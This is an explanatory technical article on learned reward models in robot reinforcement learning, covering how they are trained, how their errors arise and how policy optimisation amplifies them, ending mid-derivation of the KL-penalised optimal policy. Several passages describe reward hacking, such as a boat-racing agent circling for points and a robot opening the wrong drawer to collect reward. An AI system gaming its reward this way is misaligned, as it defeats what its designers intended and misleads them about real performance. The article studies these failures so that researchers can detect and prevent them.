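# Learned rewards in robot reinforcement learning: misspecification, over-optimisation and transfer between robots

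## How robots learn from rewards, and why the rewards are learned

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by having it attempt a task many times. Each attempt earns a numerical score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to make high-scoring attempts more common. Engineers used to write the scoring rule by hand for each task. Many robotics groups now train a neural network, called a reward model, to do the scoring. It typically takes camera images of the robot and an instruction in words, and returns a number for how well the robot carried out the instruction. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 114 methods of this kind in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*.

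Reward models make mistakes, and these matter more in training than in evaluation because the learning algorithm searches for whatever scores well. A model may score an unfamiliar robot correctly at first but incorrectly after the robot has spent thousands of attempts learning to raise its score, because training changes the behaviour that the model has to score. The model's accuracy therefore needs to be assessed separately in each case.

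### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A robot arm faces a cabinet with three stacked drawers and is given the instruction "open the middle drawer". The state $s_t$ is the whole situation at time step $t$, including the arm's joint angles, how far each drawer has slid, and whether the gripper holds a handle. The action $a_t$ is the command sent to the arm at that step, for example a small displacement of the gripper. The dynamics $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ give the probability of each possible next state when this robot takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. A pull that slides the drawer open when the grip is firm may make the fingers slip off the handle when the grip is loose.

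The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose its actions. On a physical robot, the policy rarely has the full state, so it works from camera images and joint readings. One run of the policy from start to finish is a rollout, also called a trajectory or an episode.

At each step the robot receives a reward $r_t$. Adding up the rewards of a rollout, with later ones counting for less, gives its discounted return, and a policy's quality is the average return over the rollouts it produces:

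$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $T$ its last step and $\gamma$ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 at the step when the middle drawer comes open and 0 at every other step, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Opening the drawer at step 50 then gives a return of about 0.61, and opening it at step 100 gives about 0.37, so faster success gives a higher return. A policy that opens the drawer at step 50 in half of its rollouts, and never opens it in the rest, has an expected return of about 0.30.

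This formula does not include the instruction. Designers can specify what they want only through $r_t$, and the learning algorithm increases $J$ for the reward as implemented. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

Rewards also differ in how much information they give. A success reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, while a progress reward gives partial credit. For opening a drawer, it might be 0.5 once the gripper has closed on the right handle and 1 when the drawer is open. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) compared the two types on three simulated tasks, using a learned model for each. Policies trained on the learned progress scores improved nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's own reward, while policies trained on the learned success scores did significantly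 worse.

### Why hand-written rewards are hard on physical robots

In a simulator, the drawer reward takes a line of code, because the simulator stores the position of every drawer. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studies a simulated version of this task, counts it as done when the middle drawer is at least 54 mm open. With a real cabinet, somebody has to fit a sensor to the drawer or write software that measures the opening from images, and then do the equivalent for the next task. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) lists some of the setups laboratories have used: placing objects on scales, attaching motion-capture markers to them, and having a second robot arm hold the object so that the position of its gripper reveals the object's. These setups work badly with cloth, food or anything granular. They are also usually unavailable outside the laboratory,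 so a deployed robot has no reward to keep learning from. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adds that a programmed reward often requires the perception software that learning directly from camera images is meant to avoid.

A person can instead watch every attempt and supply the rewards. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with a learned reward model when they trained a real arm to pull a drawer out. Training ran for 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the labeller had at least 86 attempts to judge for one task on one robot. With the human's rewards, the arm's success rate over 20 trials rose from 10% to 90%. With the learned model's rewards it reached 80%, or two fewer successful trials. On a second task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the arm succeeded 75% of the time with the human's rewards and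 50% with the model's. A learned reward can evidently replace much of the labeller's work, though the drop in success rate varies with the task.

### Three sources of a learned reward

Demonstrations are the oldest source of learned rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm assumes that the demonstrator was acting to maximise an unknown reward and infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, which is why *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the problem as underspecified. For example, ten demonstrations of a person opening the middle drawer fit "the middle drawer is open", "some drawer is open" and "the hand has moved back by 20 cm" equally well.

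Reward models can also learn from judgements of finished or partial attempts. A person or another model compares two attempts and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give that attempt the higher score. Training usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one attempt is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores, so only their relative values matter. Reward models can also learn from simple success labels. Singh and colleagues had their robot ask a user to label a tiny fraction of the states it visited, and it learned to arrange objects, place books and drape cloth within one to four hours of practice on each task.

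The third source is a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images or video together with text and is already trained on very large collections of both. An engineer can give it the robot's video and ask whether the middle drawer is open. This can fail without further training. In a simulated nut-assembly experiment, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf VLM often signalled success too early, and the policy never achieved the task even though its predicted reward rose throughout training. Developers therefore train VLMs further on robot video. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used more than a million recorded trajectories from 21 kinds of robot.

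### What changes from one robot to another

A different arm at the same cabinet may have a different action space: one arm takes a velocity for each joint, the other a displacement of the gripper. Its dynamics may differ too. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that two robots can accept the same displacement command and produce different physical behaviour. Reach and grip also change how a robot does the task. Their example is lifting a cup, where a different number of fingers can require a different grasp and different contact. At the cabinet, a two-fingered gripper pinches the handle, a hook pulls it from behind, and a short arm on wheels may have to back its whole base away.

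The remaining differences are in what a camera records. The second arm may be white where the first was black, and bulky enough to hide the handle. Its camera may be on the wrist instead of a tripod. If the arm moves at half the speed, ten seconds of video show half as much of the task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons why knowledge about progress is hard to transfer between robot bodies: differences in kinematics, contacts, feasible actions, viewpoints and styles of execution.

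How much each difference between robots affects a learned reward depends on the reward model's inputs. A model that scores video doesn't receive the joint commands, so a new action space affects its score only by changing the motion in the video, whereas a new camera angle changes its input directly. For a reward inferred by inverse reinforcement learning, a change in dynamics is the greater concern, because the inference relies on an assumption about what else the demonstrator's body could have done.

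### Task rewards and body costs

Engineers usually want more than an open drawer. They want it open without burnt-out motors, so the full reward has two parts:

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{task}}(s) - \sum_i w_i\, c_i(s,a)$$

The task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ depends on the cabinet, while the costs $c_i$, with weights $w_i$, depend on the robot. Typical costs, such as those for the walking robots in *Shape Your Body* (2026), include the squared joint torques, any violation of a joint's position or velocity limits, and the number of collisions between parts of the robot.

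Only the task reward can plausibly stay the same across robots. A reward for opening the middle drawer depends on whether the drawer is open, whichever robot opened it. Penalties for torque and collisions depend on the robot's body. A torque that is routine for a large arm could wreck a small one, and a penalty for collisions between forearm and base is irrelevant to a robot whose forearm cannot reach its base. Practice mostly supports this distinction. *H-Zero* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one reward formula to train many humanoids but sets some of its numbers for each body, such as the nominal height of the base, which is 0.65 m for the smallest humanoid in the set and 1.12 m for the tallest. *One Policy to Run Them All* (2024) lets the weight of every term differ from robot to robot, and *Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy For Whole-body Manipulation and Locomotion Skills*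 (2025) states that the torque and collision penalties need tuning for each legged robot that carries an arm.

However, a single set of weights can work for many different bodies if the designer averages each penalty over a robot's joints, so that robots with more joints are not penalised more. One set worked for all the computer-generated bodies in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), though the final experiments changed four weights to improve the humanoids' gait. *PolyMorph* (2026) likewise uses one formulation for at least ten named robots, both two-legged and four-legged. The formula for a body penalty may well transfer between robots, then, but the joint limits in it still have to come from each robot's specification. A reward model that has learned one robot's penalties along with the task will penalise the next robot according to limits it does not have.

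### Four ways for a learned reward to go wrong

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard historical example, a learning agent in a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players without finishing the race.

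Suppose the true reward on the drawer task is 1 for a rollout that ends with the middle drawer open and 0 for any other. Suppose also that the learned reward model gives 0.8 on average to rollouts that end with the middle drawer open, 0.7 to rollouts that open the upper drawer, and 0.1 to rollouts in which the arm fumbles and opens nothing.

Reward misspecification is a systematic difference between the reward used in training and the true reward that exists before anyone optimises a policy. The 0.7 for the upper drawer is a clear example, and an engineer could find it by scoring old recordings. The error may come from bad labels or from a model that generalised incorrectly from good ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the second case misgeneralisation and treats it separately.

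Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designers wanted: here, opening the upper drawer and collecting 0.7. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn the idea into a test. A learned reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{learned}}(\pi) < J_{\text{learned}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

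Suppose policy $\pi$ opens the middle drawer, which is the correct one, half the time and fumbles otherwise, while policy $\pi'$ opens the middle drawer 30% of the time and the upper drawer 70%. The true average reward is 0.5 for $\pi$ and 0.3 for $\pi'$, but the learned averages are 0.45 and 0.73. The worse policy gets the higher learned average even though the reward model scores the correct drawer above every other outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that reward hacking can also exploit a flaw in the environment. If a simulated drawer springs open whenever the gripper passes through the cabinet wall, the reward may be reasonable, but the simulator needs repair.

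Over-optimisation is training against an imperfect reward until its errors are amplified or true performance falls. An untrained policy might open the upper drawer by accident in one rollout out of twenty, earn its reward of 0.7, and do little harm. If training raises that to eight in twenty, the policy has been over-optimised. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern in which the true reward first rises with the learned one, then drops while the learned one keeps rising. Over-optimisation can also occur without that drop, as when Luo and colleagues saw correct and wrong-drawer openings increase together.

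Transfer fails when a reward model that scores one robot correctly misjudges another. Suppose the developers fix the upper-drawer error for the first arm, then bring in the second arm, whose bulky gripper hides the handles. The model gives the second arm's good openings a score of 0.3. For the second arm, this is misspecification, and it can appear without any training. Alternatively, the model may score the second arm's early rollouts correctly, but training may then lead the arm into behaviour that those rollouts never contained and that the model misjudges.

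### Noise, poor search and other lookalikes

Random noise in the reward is a milder problem. The learned score of a rollout is the true score plus a bias $b$ and a random error $\varepsilon$ that averages zero. If $\varepsilon$ has a typical size of 0.2 and is independent from one rollout to the next, it shifts the average over 100 rollouts by about 0.02. The noise slows learning, but more data reduces its effect. Averaging does not reduce $b$, so the 0.7 for the upper drawer remains. However, neural networks commonly return the same number each time they receive the same video. Errors that look random across a collection of videos can therefore be repeatable for any one behaviour, and a policy can learn to repeat a behaviour that the network scores too highly.

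A policy may also fail because the learning algorithm never found good behaviour, however good the reward. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) trained policies on four simulated manipulation tasks with costs for jerk and effort. Standard algorithms succeeded 62.1% of the time. Training first on the task reward alone and adding the costs later raised success to 97.6%. It also raised the average full reward, which shows that the standard algorithms had missed behaviour that scored better under the same reward. Freitag and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy gets stuck in this way, for instance by standing still to save energy. But if doing the task would have scored higher than standing still, the problem is the algorithm's search, not the reward.

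A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct and the algorithm is competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this as a distinct problem. For example, if the middle drawer had a red handle throughout training, the policy may have learned to pull red handles, in which case it will pull the wrong drawer in a kitchen with different colours.

An experimenter can test whether a failure comes from the learned reward or from the algorithm's search for a policy by running the same algorithm from the same starting policy on the true reward. Luo and colleagues use this control. If that run learns to open the middle drawer and the run on the learned reward ends up at the upper one, the algorithm was capable of the task and the learned reward caused the failure.

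## How robot reward models are trained and what errors training leaves in them

Developers train reward models on scored videos of robot behaviour, but they have far more videos than scores. Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that many reward models draw on, holds about a million of them from 22 kinds of robot. Each demonstration comes with an instruction but no record of how much of the task the robot had completed at each moment. Developers therefore derive substitute scores from elapsed time, a few human labels, edited videos or another model's output. These scores can match real progress closely in expert videos and still be wrong for the clumsier attempts of a robot that is learning.

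### Elapsed time as a substitute for progress

The cheapest substitute is time. If an expert takes $T$ frames to finish a task, the developer labels frame $t$ with a progress of $t/T$, so the halfway frame gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a small network on labels of this kind. The network takes an instruction $z$ and the video up to frame $t$, written $o_{1:t}$, and outputs a progress score $R$. Training minimises

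$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2$$

The left-hand sum covers videos that match the instruction, and the right-hand sum covers $o^{\text{other}}$, a video of an unrelated task whose correct score is zero throughout.

Suppose every expert video of opening the middle drawer has ten frames. The expert grips the handle at frame 4 and has the drawer open at frame 10. A network that ignores the images and returns the frame number divided by ten has zero error on the left-hand sum. Suppose a robot then grips the handle at frame 4 and stalls there.

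| | Frame 2 | Frame 4 | Frame 6 | Frame 8 | Frame 10 | Sum of all ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the expert video | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Frame counter's score for the stalled attempt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Correct progress in the stalled attempt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

The frame counter gives the stalled robot as much reward as a successful one. It can fit the labels closely even when the demonstrations differ in length. If the experts took between 8 and 12 frames, the same counter, capped at 1, would be within 0.2 of every label.

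The right-hand sum heavily penalises pure counting. On a ten-frame video of an unrelated task, the counter's squared errors add up to 3.85. But a network can avoid this penalty by counting frames only when the cabinet is in view. Recognising the scene is enough to fit the training data, because a video drawn at random from hundreds of thousands will usually show a different scene. However, a network that relies on this will not detect the error when a robot opens the upper drawer of the same cabinet.

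ReWiND's reward model is a transformer, which normally receives a code with each frame that gives the frame's position in the video. Zhang and colleagues warn that the network can "cheat" by reading progress off these codes, so they attach a code to the first frame only. When they put codes on every frame as an experiment, the rank correlation between score and time on demonstrations of unseen tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.85. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree and −1 when they are opposite.) A developer who tested only on demonstrations would therefore have picked the version with codes on every frame, but it was worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts from policies in training, where its correlation with the true order fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

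ReWiND's other defence, which gives the model its name, is to train on rewound videos. An expert video plays forward to some frame and then backwards for a while, with the labels falling as it rewinds. If the ten-frame drawer video plays forward to frame 6 and then back three frames, the last four labels are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A model that only counted frames would predict 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the last three, so counting no longer fits the data. Without rewound videos, ReWiND's rank correlation on policy rollouts dropped from 0.82 to 0.56.

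Rewinding teaches the network about one kind of failure, in which the robot undoes its own work. A rewound video of a drawer being opened shows a hand pushing it shut. When a gripper really slips, the hand moves away and the drawer stays where it was. Zhang and colleagues concede that some rewound videos are physically implausible, but argue that these do no harm because the robot will never produce them. That answers the concern about implausible videos, but not the problem of real failures that no rewound video resembles, such as stalling or opening the wrong drawer.

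Time labels also cause errors in a network that does track the drawer. Suppose one expert spends six of ten frames reaching and gripping the handle, while another spends three of ten. The same image, a gripped handle on a closed drawer, then has the label 0.6 in one video and 0.3 in the other. The average minimises squared error, so the network learns 0.45, a value that depends on how fast the experts worked. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2026 survey of progress rewards that real progress is uneven, with long plateaus during searching or careful alignment and sudden jumps when the robot completes a subgoal.

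Another error arises because operators often keep recording after the task is done. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues watched ten videos from each dataset, marked the frame at which the robot had finished, and moved the point of full progress to match, typically to between 80% and 95% of the video's length. They set one cut-off per dataset, so some error remains in individual videos. They dropped the progress labels for datasets in which finishing times varied too much.

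### Human-marked stages and a goal image

For *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the frames where one stage of a task ends and the next begins. *Robo-Dopamine* then spreads an equal number of sample points over each stage and raises the progress label evenly from point to point. If the drawer task has two stages, reaching for the handle and pulling, a gripped handle gets a label of 0.5 whether the expert took three frames to get there or six. Within a stage, the label still depends on time. Giving every stage an equal share of progress is also a convention. If the annotators split the pull into two stages, the same gripped handle gets a label of only 0.33.

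Robo-Dopamine's network predicts relative progress. It receives the instruction and images of the starting state, the goal state, and two moments called "before" and "after", with several camera views of each. If $\Phi_p$ is the progress at the "before" moment and $\Phi_q$ the progress at the "after" moment, the network learns to predict a quantity that Tan and colleagues call a hop:

$$H = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi_q - \Phi_p}{1 - \Phi_p} & \text{if the robot advanced} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi_q - \Phi_p}{\Phi_p} & \text{if it went backwards} \end{cases}$$

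Going from 0.4 to 0.7 in progress is a hop of 0.5, because the robot has covered half of the remaining distance to the goal. Falling from 0.4 to 0.1 is a hop of −0.75, because it has lost three quarters of its progress. The training set holds 35 million such examples, from about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people.

This scaling keeps the running total between 0 and 1 however many hops the system adds up, but the total can still be wrong. If the network wrongly predicts a hop of 0.05 at each of 20 steps in which nothing moves, the estimated progress climbs from 0 to 0.64. To limit this drift, Tan and colleagues average the step-by-step estimate with two others, one measured directly from the starting image and one from the goal image.

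A goal image shows which drawer the designers mean, but it also records irrelevant details such as the arm's final pose, the lighting and the camera angle. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists viewpoint, embodiment, object appearance and scene layout among the changes that can disrupt visual goals. An arm that copies the pose in the goal image could be rewarded for the pose even though the drawer is still closed.

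Tan and colleagues warn that no training set covers every state a learning robot will reach, and that their model may give falsely high scores in unfamiliar ones. Their optional check compares the progress estimated from the starting image with the progress estimated from the goal image. The two estimates tend to disagree in unfamiliar states, and when they do, the system largely keeps its previous progress value. The check misses any error that both estimates share, and they may share some because the same network produces both.

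### One score for a whole attempt

RoboReward scores an attempt once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, 3 means good progress with a major requirement violated, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. Lee and colleagues could give all the Open X-Embodiment demonstrations a 5, so they edited the demonstrations in two ways to produce examples with low scores.

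One edit keeps the video and changes the instruction. For a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot on the stove, a chain of language models might propose "place pepper in the shelf", which the video satisfies only partly, or "clean the pot on the stove", which it doesn't satisfy at all. The correct score for the same video now depends on the instruction, so the reward model has to use it. The other edit keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so a successful attempt becomes an unfinished one. A VLM then checks each edited example against the scoring rules and discards any that don't fit. Lee and colleagues concede that some wrong labels may get past this check.

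They also added real rollouts from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites run robot policies on one type of arm and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an openly available VLM, on the combined 45,072 training examples, leaving its image-processing layers unchanged.

Because the scoring rules refer to the final state, a robot that knocks over a glass but leaves the drawer open as instructed can earn a 5 unless the damage counts as part of the task. Shortened videos can cause a different error. Liang and colleagues report that most operators end a recording only after moving the arm back towards a neutral pose, so complete videos will often end with the arm withdrawn, and shortened ones with the arm still at work. A model could learn to treat a withdrawn arm as a sign of success, and then give a high score to a robot that backs away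 from a drawer it has not opened.

Lee and colleagues measured what the edited examples contribute by retraining the smaller model without them. Its average error on their benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points on the five-point scale. Removing only the shortened videos raised the error to 1.075. But on the RoboArena part of the benchmark, the error was almost the same with the edited examples (0.806) as without them (0.797). The rest of the benchmark comes from the same editing process as the training data, although people checked its labels. The edits therefore clearly help a model judge edited examples, but this experiment provides no evidence that they help it judge real rollouts on the RoboArena arm.

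### Comparisons between attempts

A failed attempt is hard to label frame by frame but easy to rank below a successful one, so comparisons let developers use failures without scoring them. Comparisons have a known weakness called causal confusion, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters. If every preferred video happens to end with the arm on the left, the arm's position explains the preferences as well as the open drawer does. Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) and found that irrelevant features, inconsistent preferences and information missing from the model's input all made it worse. Policies trained on the resulting rewards tended to leave the range of the training data and reach behaviour with a high learned reward and a low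 true one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) later named the problem "reward confusion".

More recent work on video-based models has identified some of the misleading features, including the frame codes in ReWiND. Liang and colleagues guarded against two others when they built Robometer. They cut both videos in a comparison to eight frames, so that the model could not use length to judge quality. When they compared videos of different tasks, they drew half of the pairs from a single dataset, so that the model could not always tell the videos apart by how the laboratory looked.

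Robometer starts from the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and learns from three losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

The progress loss uses the target $t/T$ on expert videos. Robometer divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, predicts a probability for each, and uses the probability-weighted average as its score. If a gripped handle was labelled 0.3 in one video and 0.6 in another, the bins can represent both labels, but the average is still near 0.45. The success loss trains a second output to distinguish finished frames from unfinished ones. The preference loss trains a third output to predict which of two videos better carries out the instruction.

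There are three kinds of training pair. The first combines a better attempt at a task with a worse one. The second combines a video that matches the instruction with a video of a different task, whose progress target is zero. The third combines an expert video with a rewound version of itself, which has falling progress targets. About 140,000 of the roughly one million training videos come from collections that mix successes and failures, and simulators produced nearly three quarters of those 140,000.

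Liang and colleagues used videos from three universities, filmed in scenes absent from the training data, to test the effect of each ingredient. Their main measure was Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a value of 0.31 means the model orders about 66 of every 100 pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82.

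| Robometer's training | Correlation of score with time, on successful videos | Kendall rank correlation, across failed, partial and successful attempts | Average score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time is almost the same in all three rows. The model trained on progress labels alone tracks progress through successful videos nearly perfectly, yet it scores successes only 0.08 higher than failures on average. Liang and colleagues also removed one kind of pair at a time from the full recipe. The rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without rewound videos, to 0.56 without mismatched instructions, and to 0.585 without pairs of better and worse attempts.

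However, this design separates the preference output from the progress output, and a robot in training usually receives the progress score. Liang and colleagues apply no progress loss to most failed videos, because they have no reliable labels for them. Comparisons improve the progress score only indirectly, through the layers that the outputs share. The score for a real failure is therefore largely extrapolated from expert videos, rewound videos and videos of the wrong task. The alternative, applying the Bradley–Terry model to a single score for each video, did worse in their test, with a rank correlation of 0.325.

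### Vision-language models without robot training

A developer can skip reward training and use a general VLM as the scorer. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which a VLM receives the frames of a video with an instruction and returns a completion percentage for each frame. When the frames were in order, VLMs often returned steadily rising percentages whatever the robot did. The frame counter made the same error, but these VLMs had never trained on $t/T$ labels. GVL therefore shuffles the frames. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, also includes a note that the robot may not be an expert and a request for a negative percentage if a frame is worse than the starting scene.

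Shuffling the frames removes the cue from their order, but it also removes the motion. A lid that strikes a bowl on its way to the table affects GVL's score only if a sampled frame shows the contact or its result. Eight frames spread over a 24-second video are more than three seconds apart, so brief events can easily fall between them. The same is true for a trained model that samples sparsely.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that open-source VLMs do badly at GVL's task mainly because they are poor at writing numbers. Their method avoids numbers. It gives the VLM a video and the statement that the video shows a robot completing the instruction, asks whether the statement is true, and reads off the probability that the next word is "True":

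$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid o_{1:t}, z)$$

If that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5 during an attempt, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7. The reward depends on how plausible completion is, so a half-open drawer doesn't necessarily receive a value halfway between those for a closed drawer and a fully open one.

To draw progress curves, Chen and colleagues rescale each video's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A failed attempt whose probability rises only from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore also finishes at 1. They use the rescaled scores only for analysis and recommend the raw scores for comparing attempts. Adding the markers that format a prompt as a conversation can substantially reduce performance. Chen and colleagues chose the word "True" because its probability separated successful from failed attempts better than the probabilities of other words did.

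An earlier version of their method measured the probability of the instruction itself, given the video, and worked less well. They suspect that seeing an object raises the probability of its name, so the word "apple" in "peel the apple" becomes likely as soon as an apple appears, whether or not the robot peels it.

### Do reward models go wrong because they lack failures?

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that many of these errors arise because developers train reward models almost entirely on good behaviour, so the models score bad behaviour too highly. Collecting data on robot failures is slow and sometimes dangerous, and laboratories usually discard the failure data they have.

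Tian and colleagues tested three reward models: ReWiND, which they trained on Open X-Embodiment; GVL, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the VLM; and Robo-Dopamine, with a goal image from a successful rollout that was excluded from the test. The test data were two to six RoboArena rollouts for each of 723 tasks. For every pair of rollouts with different human scores, they checked whether the reward model ranked the two in the same order as the human, which random guessing would do half the time.

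On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, the three models agreed with the human order on 72% to 77% of pairs. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and for pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for the 47 tool-use tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard.

Two videos illustrate the problem. In one, the team's own robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In the other, the robot had to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate and spilled some. The scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising during the spill.

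Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference. Adding images from real failure videos improved accuracy by about 8% on pick-and-place and on pushing and pulling. For harder tasks, the model also needed a reward for each frame of the failed video. RoboArena doesn't include per-frame rewards, so the team had GVL score a pair of rollouts ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the worse rollout's scores as the example. This improved accuracy by about 10% even on tool use and pouring. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the result applies to tasks for which somebody has already recorded failures.

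Some of the disagreement with humans may arise because Tian and colleagues score a rollout by adding up its frame scores, which rewards duration if rollouts differ in length. In the drawer example, a success in ten frames totals 5.5, but a robot that stalls at 0.4 for the rest of a 20-frame attempt totals 7.4, even though each frame score is correct. The test also counts every difference in human scores, however small, so part of the remaining error may be noise in the human judgements.

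Weak grounding in language, meaning that the score depends too little on the instruction, is a serious rival explanation. The instruction for the lid included an explicit warning not to hit the bowl, so a model that used the whole sentence would have had the information it needed. The failed attempt to help GVL with written descriptions also supports this explanation, and Tian and colleagues conclude that current VLMs struggle to connect written criteria with physical behaviour.

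Chen and colleagues measured this kind of grounding directly. They scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and calculated the share of the total score that went to correct pairs. Chance would give 0.05. TOPReward reached 0.420 and Robometer only 0.149, even though Robometer's training includes both failures and mismatched instructions. In a similar test by Liang and colleagues on their own videos, Robometer distinguished right from wrong instructions better than the other models compared. Because each team found its own model ahead, the size of Robometer's weakness remains uncertain. But if Chen and colleagues are roughly right, training on failures does not by itself make a model attend to the instruction.

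Robometer's ablation gives a rough comparison between the effects of the training method and of failure data. Adding comparisons without any failed attempts raised the rank correlation by 0.23, and adding failures raised it by another 0.10. On LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks, failures added more than comparisons did (0.18 against 0.11). Liang and colleagues had created the LIBERO failures for both training and testing by adding random noise to recorded actions, so failure data seem to help most when the test failures resemble those in training. Learning from failures also requires a capable network. A larger version of ReWiND's network, trained on Robometer's data with the progress and preference losses, reached a rank correlation of only 0.01.

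Tian and colleagues answer several other objections. One is that cameras miss forces and touch, and they reply that people judge the same behaviour accurately without them. That is a good reply about touch, but it doesn't cover events that occur between the frames a model samples. VLMs are trained on many internet videos of accidents, but few of these show robots and come with human judgements of what went wrong. A model that estimates its own uncertainty would still need examples of failure, because the rate at which it classifies failures as successes can't be measured on successes alone.

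The evidence supports their recommendation to collect failures more strongly than the claim that missing failures are the main cause of the errors. It also suggests that variety matters. When Lee and colleagues removed the edited examples from RoboReward's training data, the data still included all the real RoboArena failures, with human scores, but these came from a single type of arm. The model's error on the whole benchmark rose by more than two thirds.

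## Why optimising a policy amplifies the errors of its reward

Training against a reward model makes high-scoring rollouts more common, even when their scores are wrong. How much more common an overrated rollout becomes depends on its score relative to the robot's other rollouts and on how strongly the algorithm optimises. For an idealised policy, a short formula gives the exact change.

### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

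Developers often limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two policies behave:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the new one, and $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the new policy produces rollout $\tau$. To estimate the divergence, one samples rollouts from the new policy, computes how many times more likely each is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically and large if the new policy often does what the old one rarely did. Suppose a policy used to open the middle drawer in half of its rollouts and now opens it every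 time, using the same technique. Each of its rollouts is now twice as likely as before, so the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

With $r(\tau)$ as the learned score of a whole rollout, the training objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets the reward dominate, so $1/\beta$ measures the strength of optimisation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the best policy for this objective is the old one with every rollout reweighted by its exponentiated reward:

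$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

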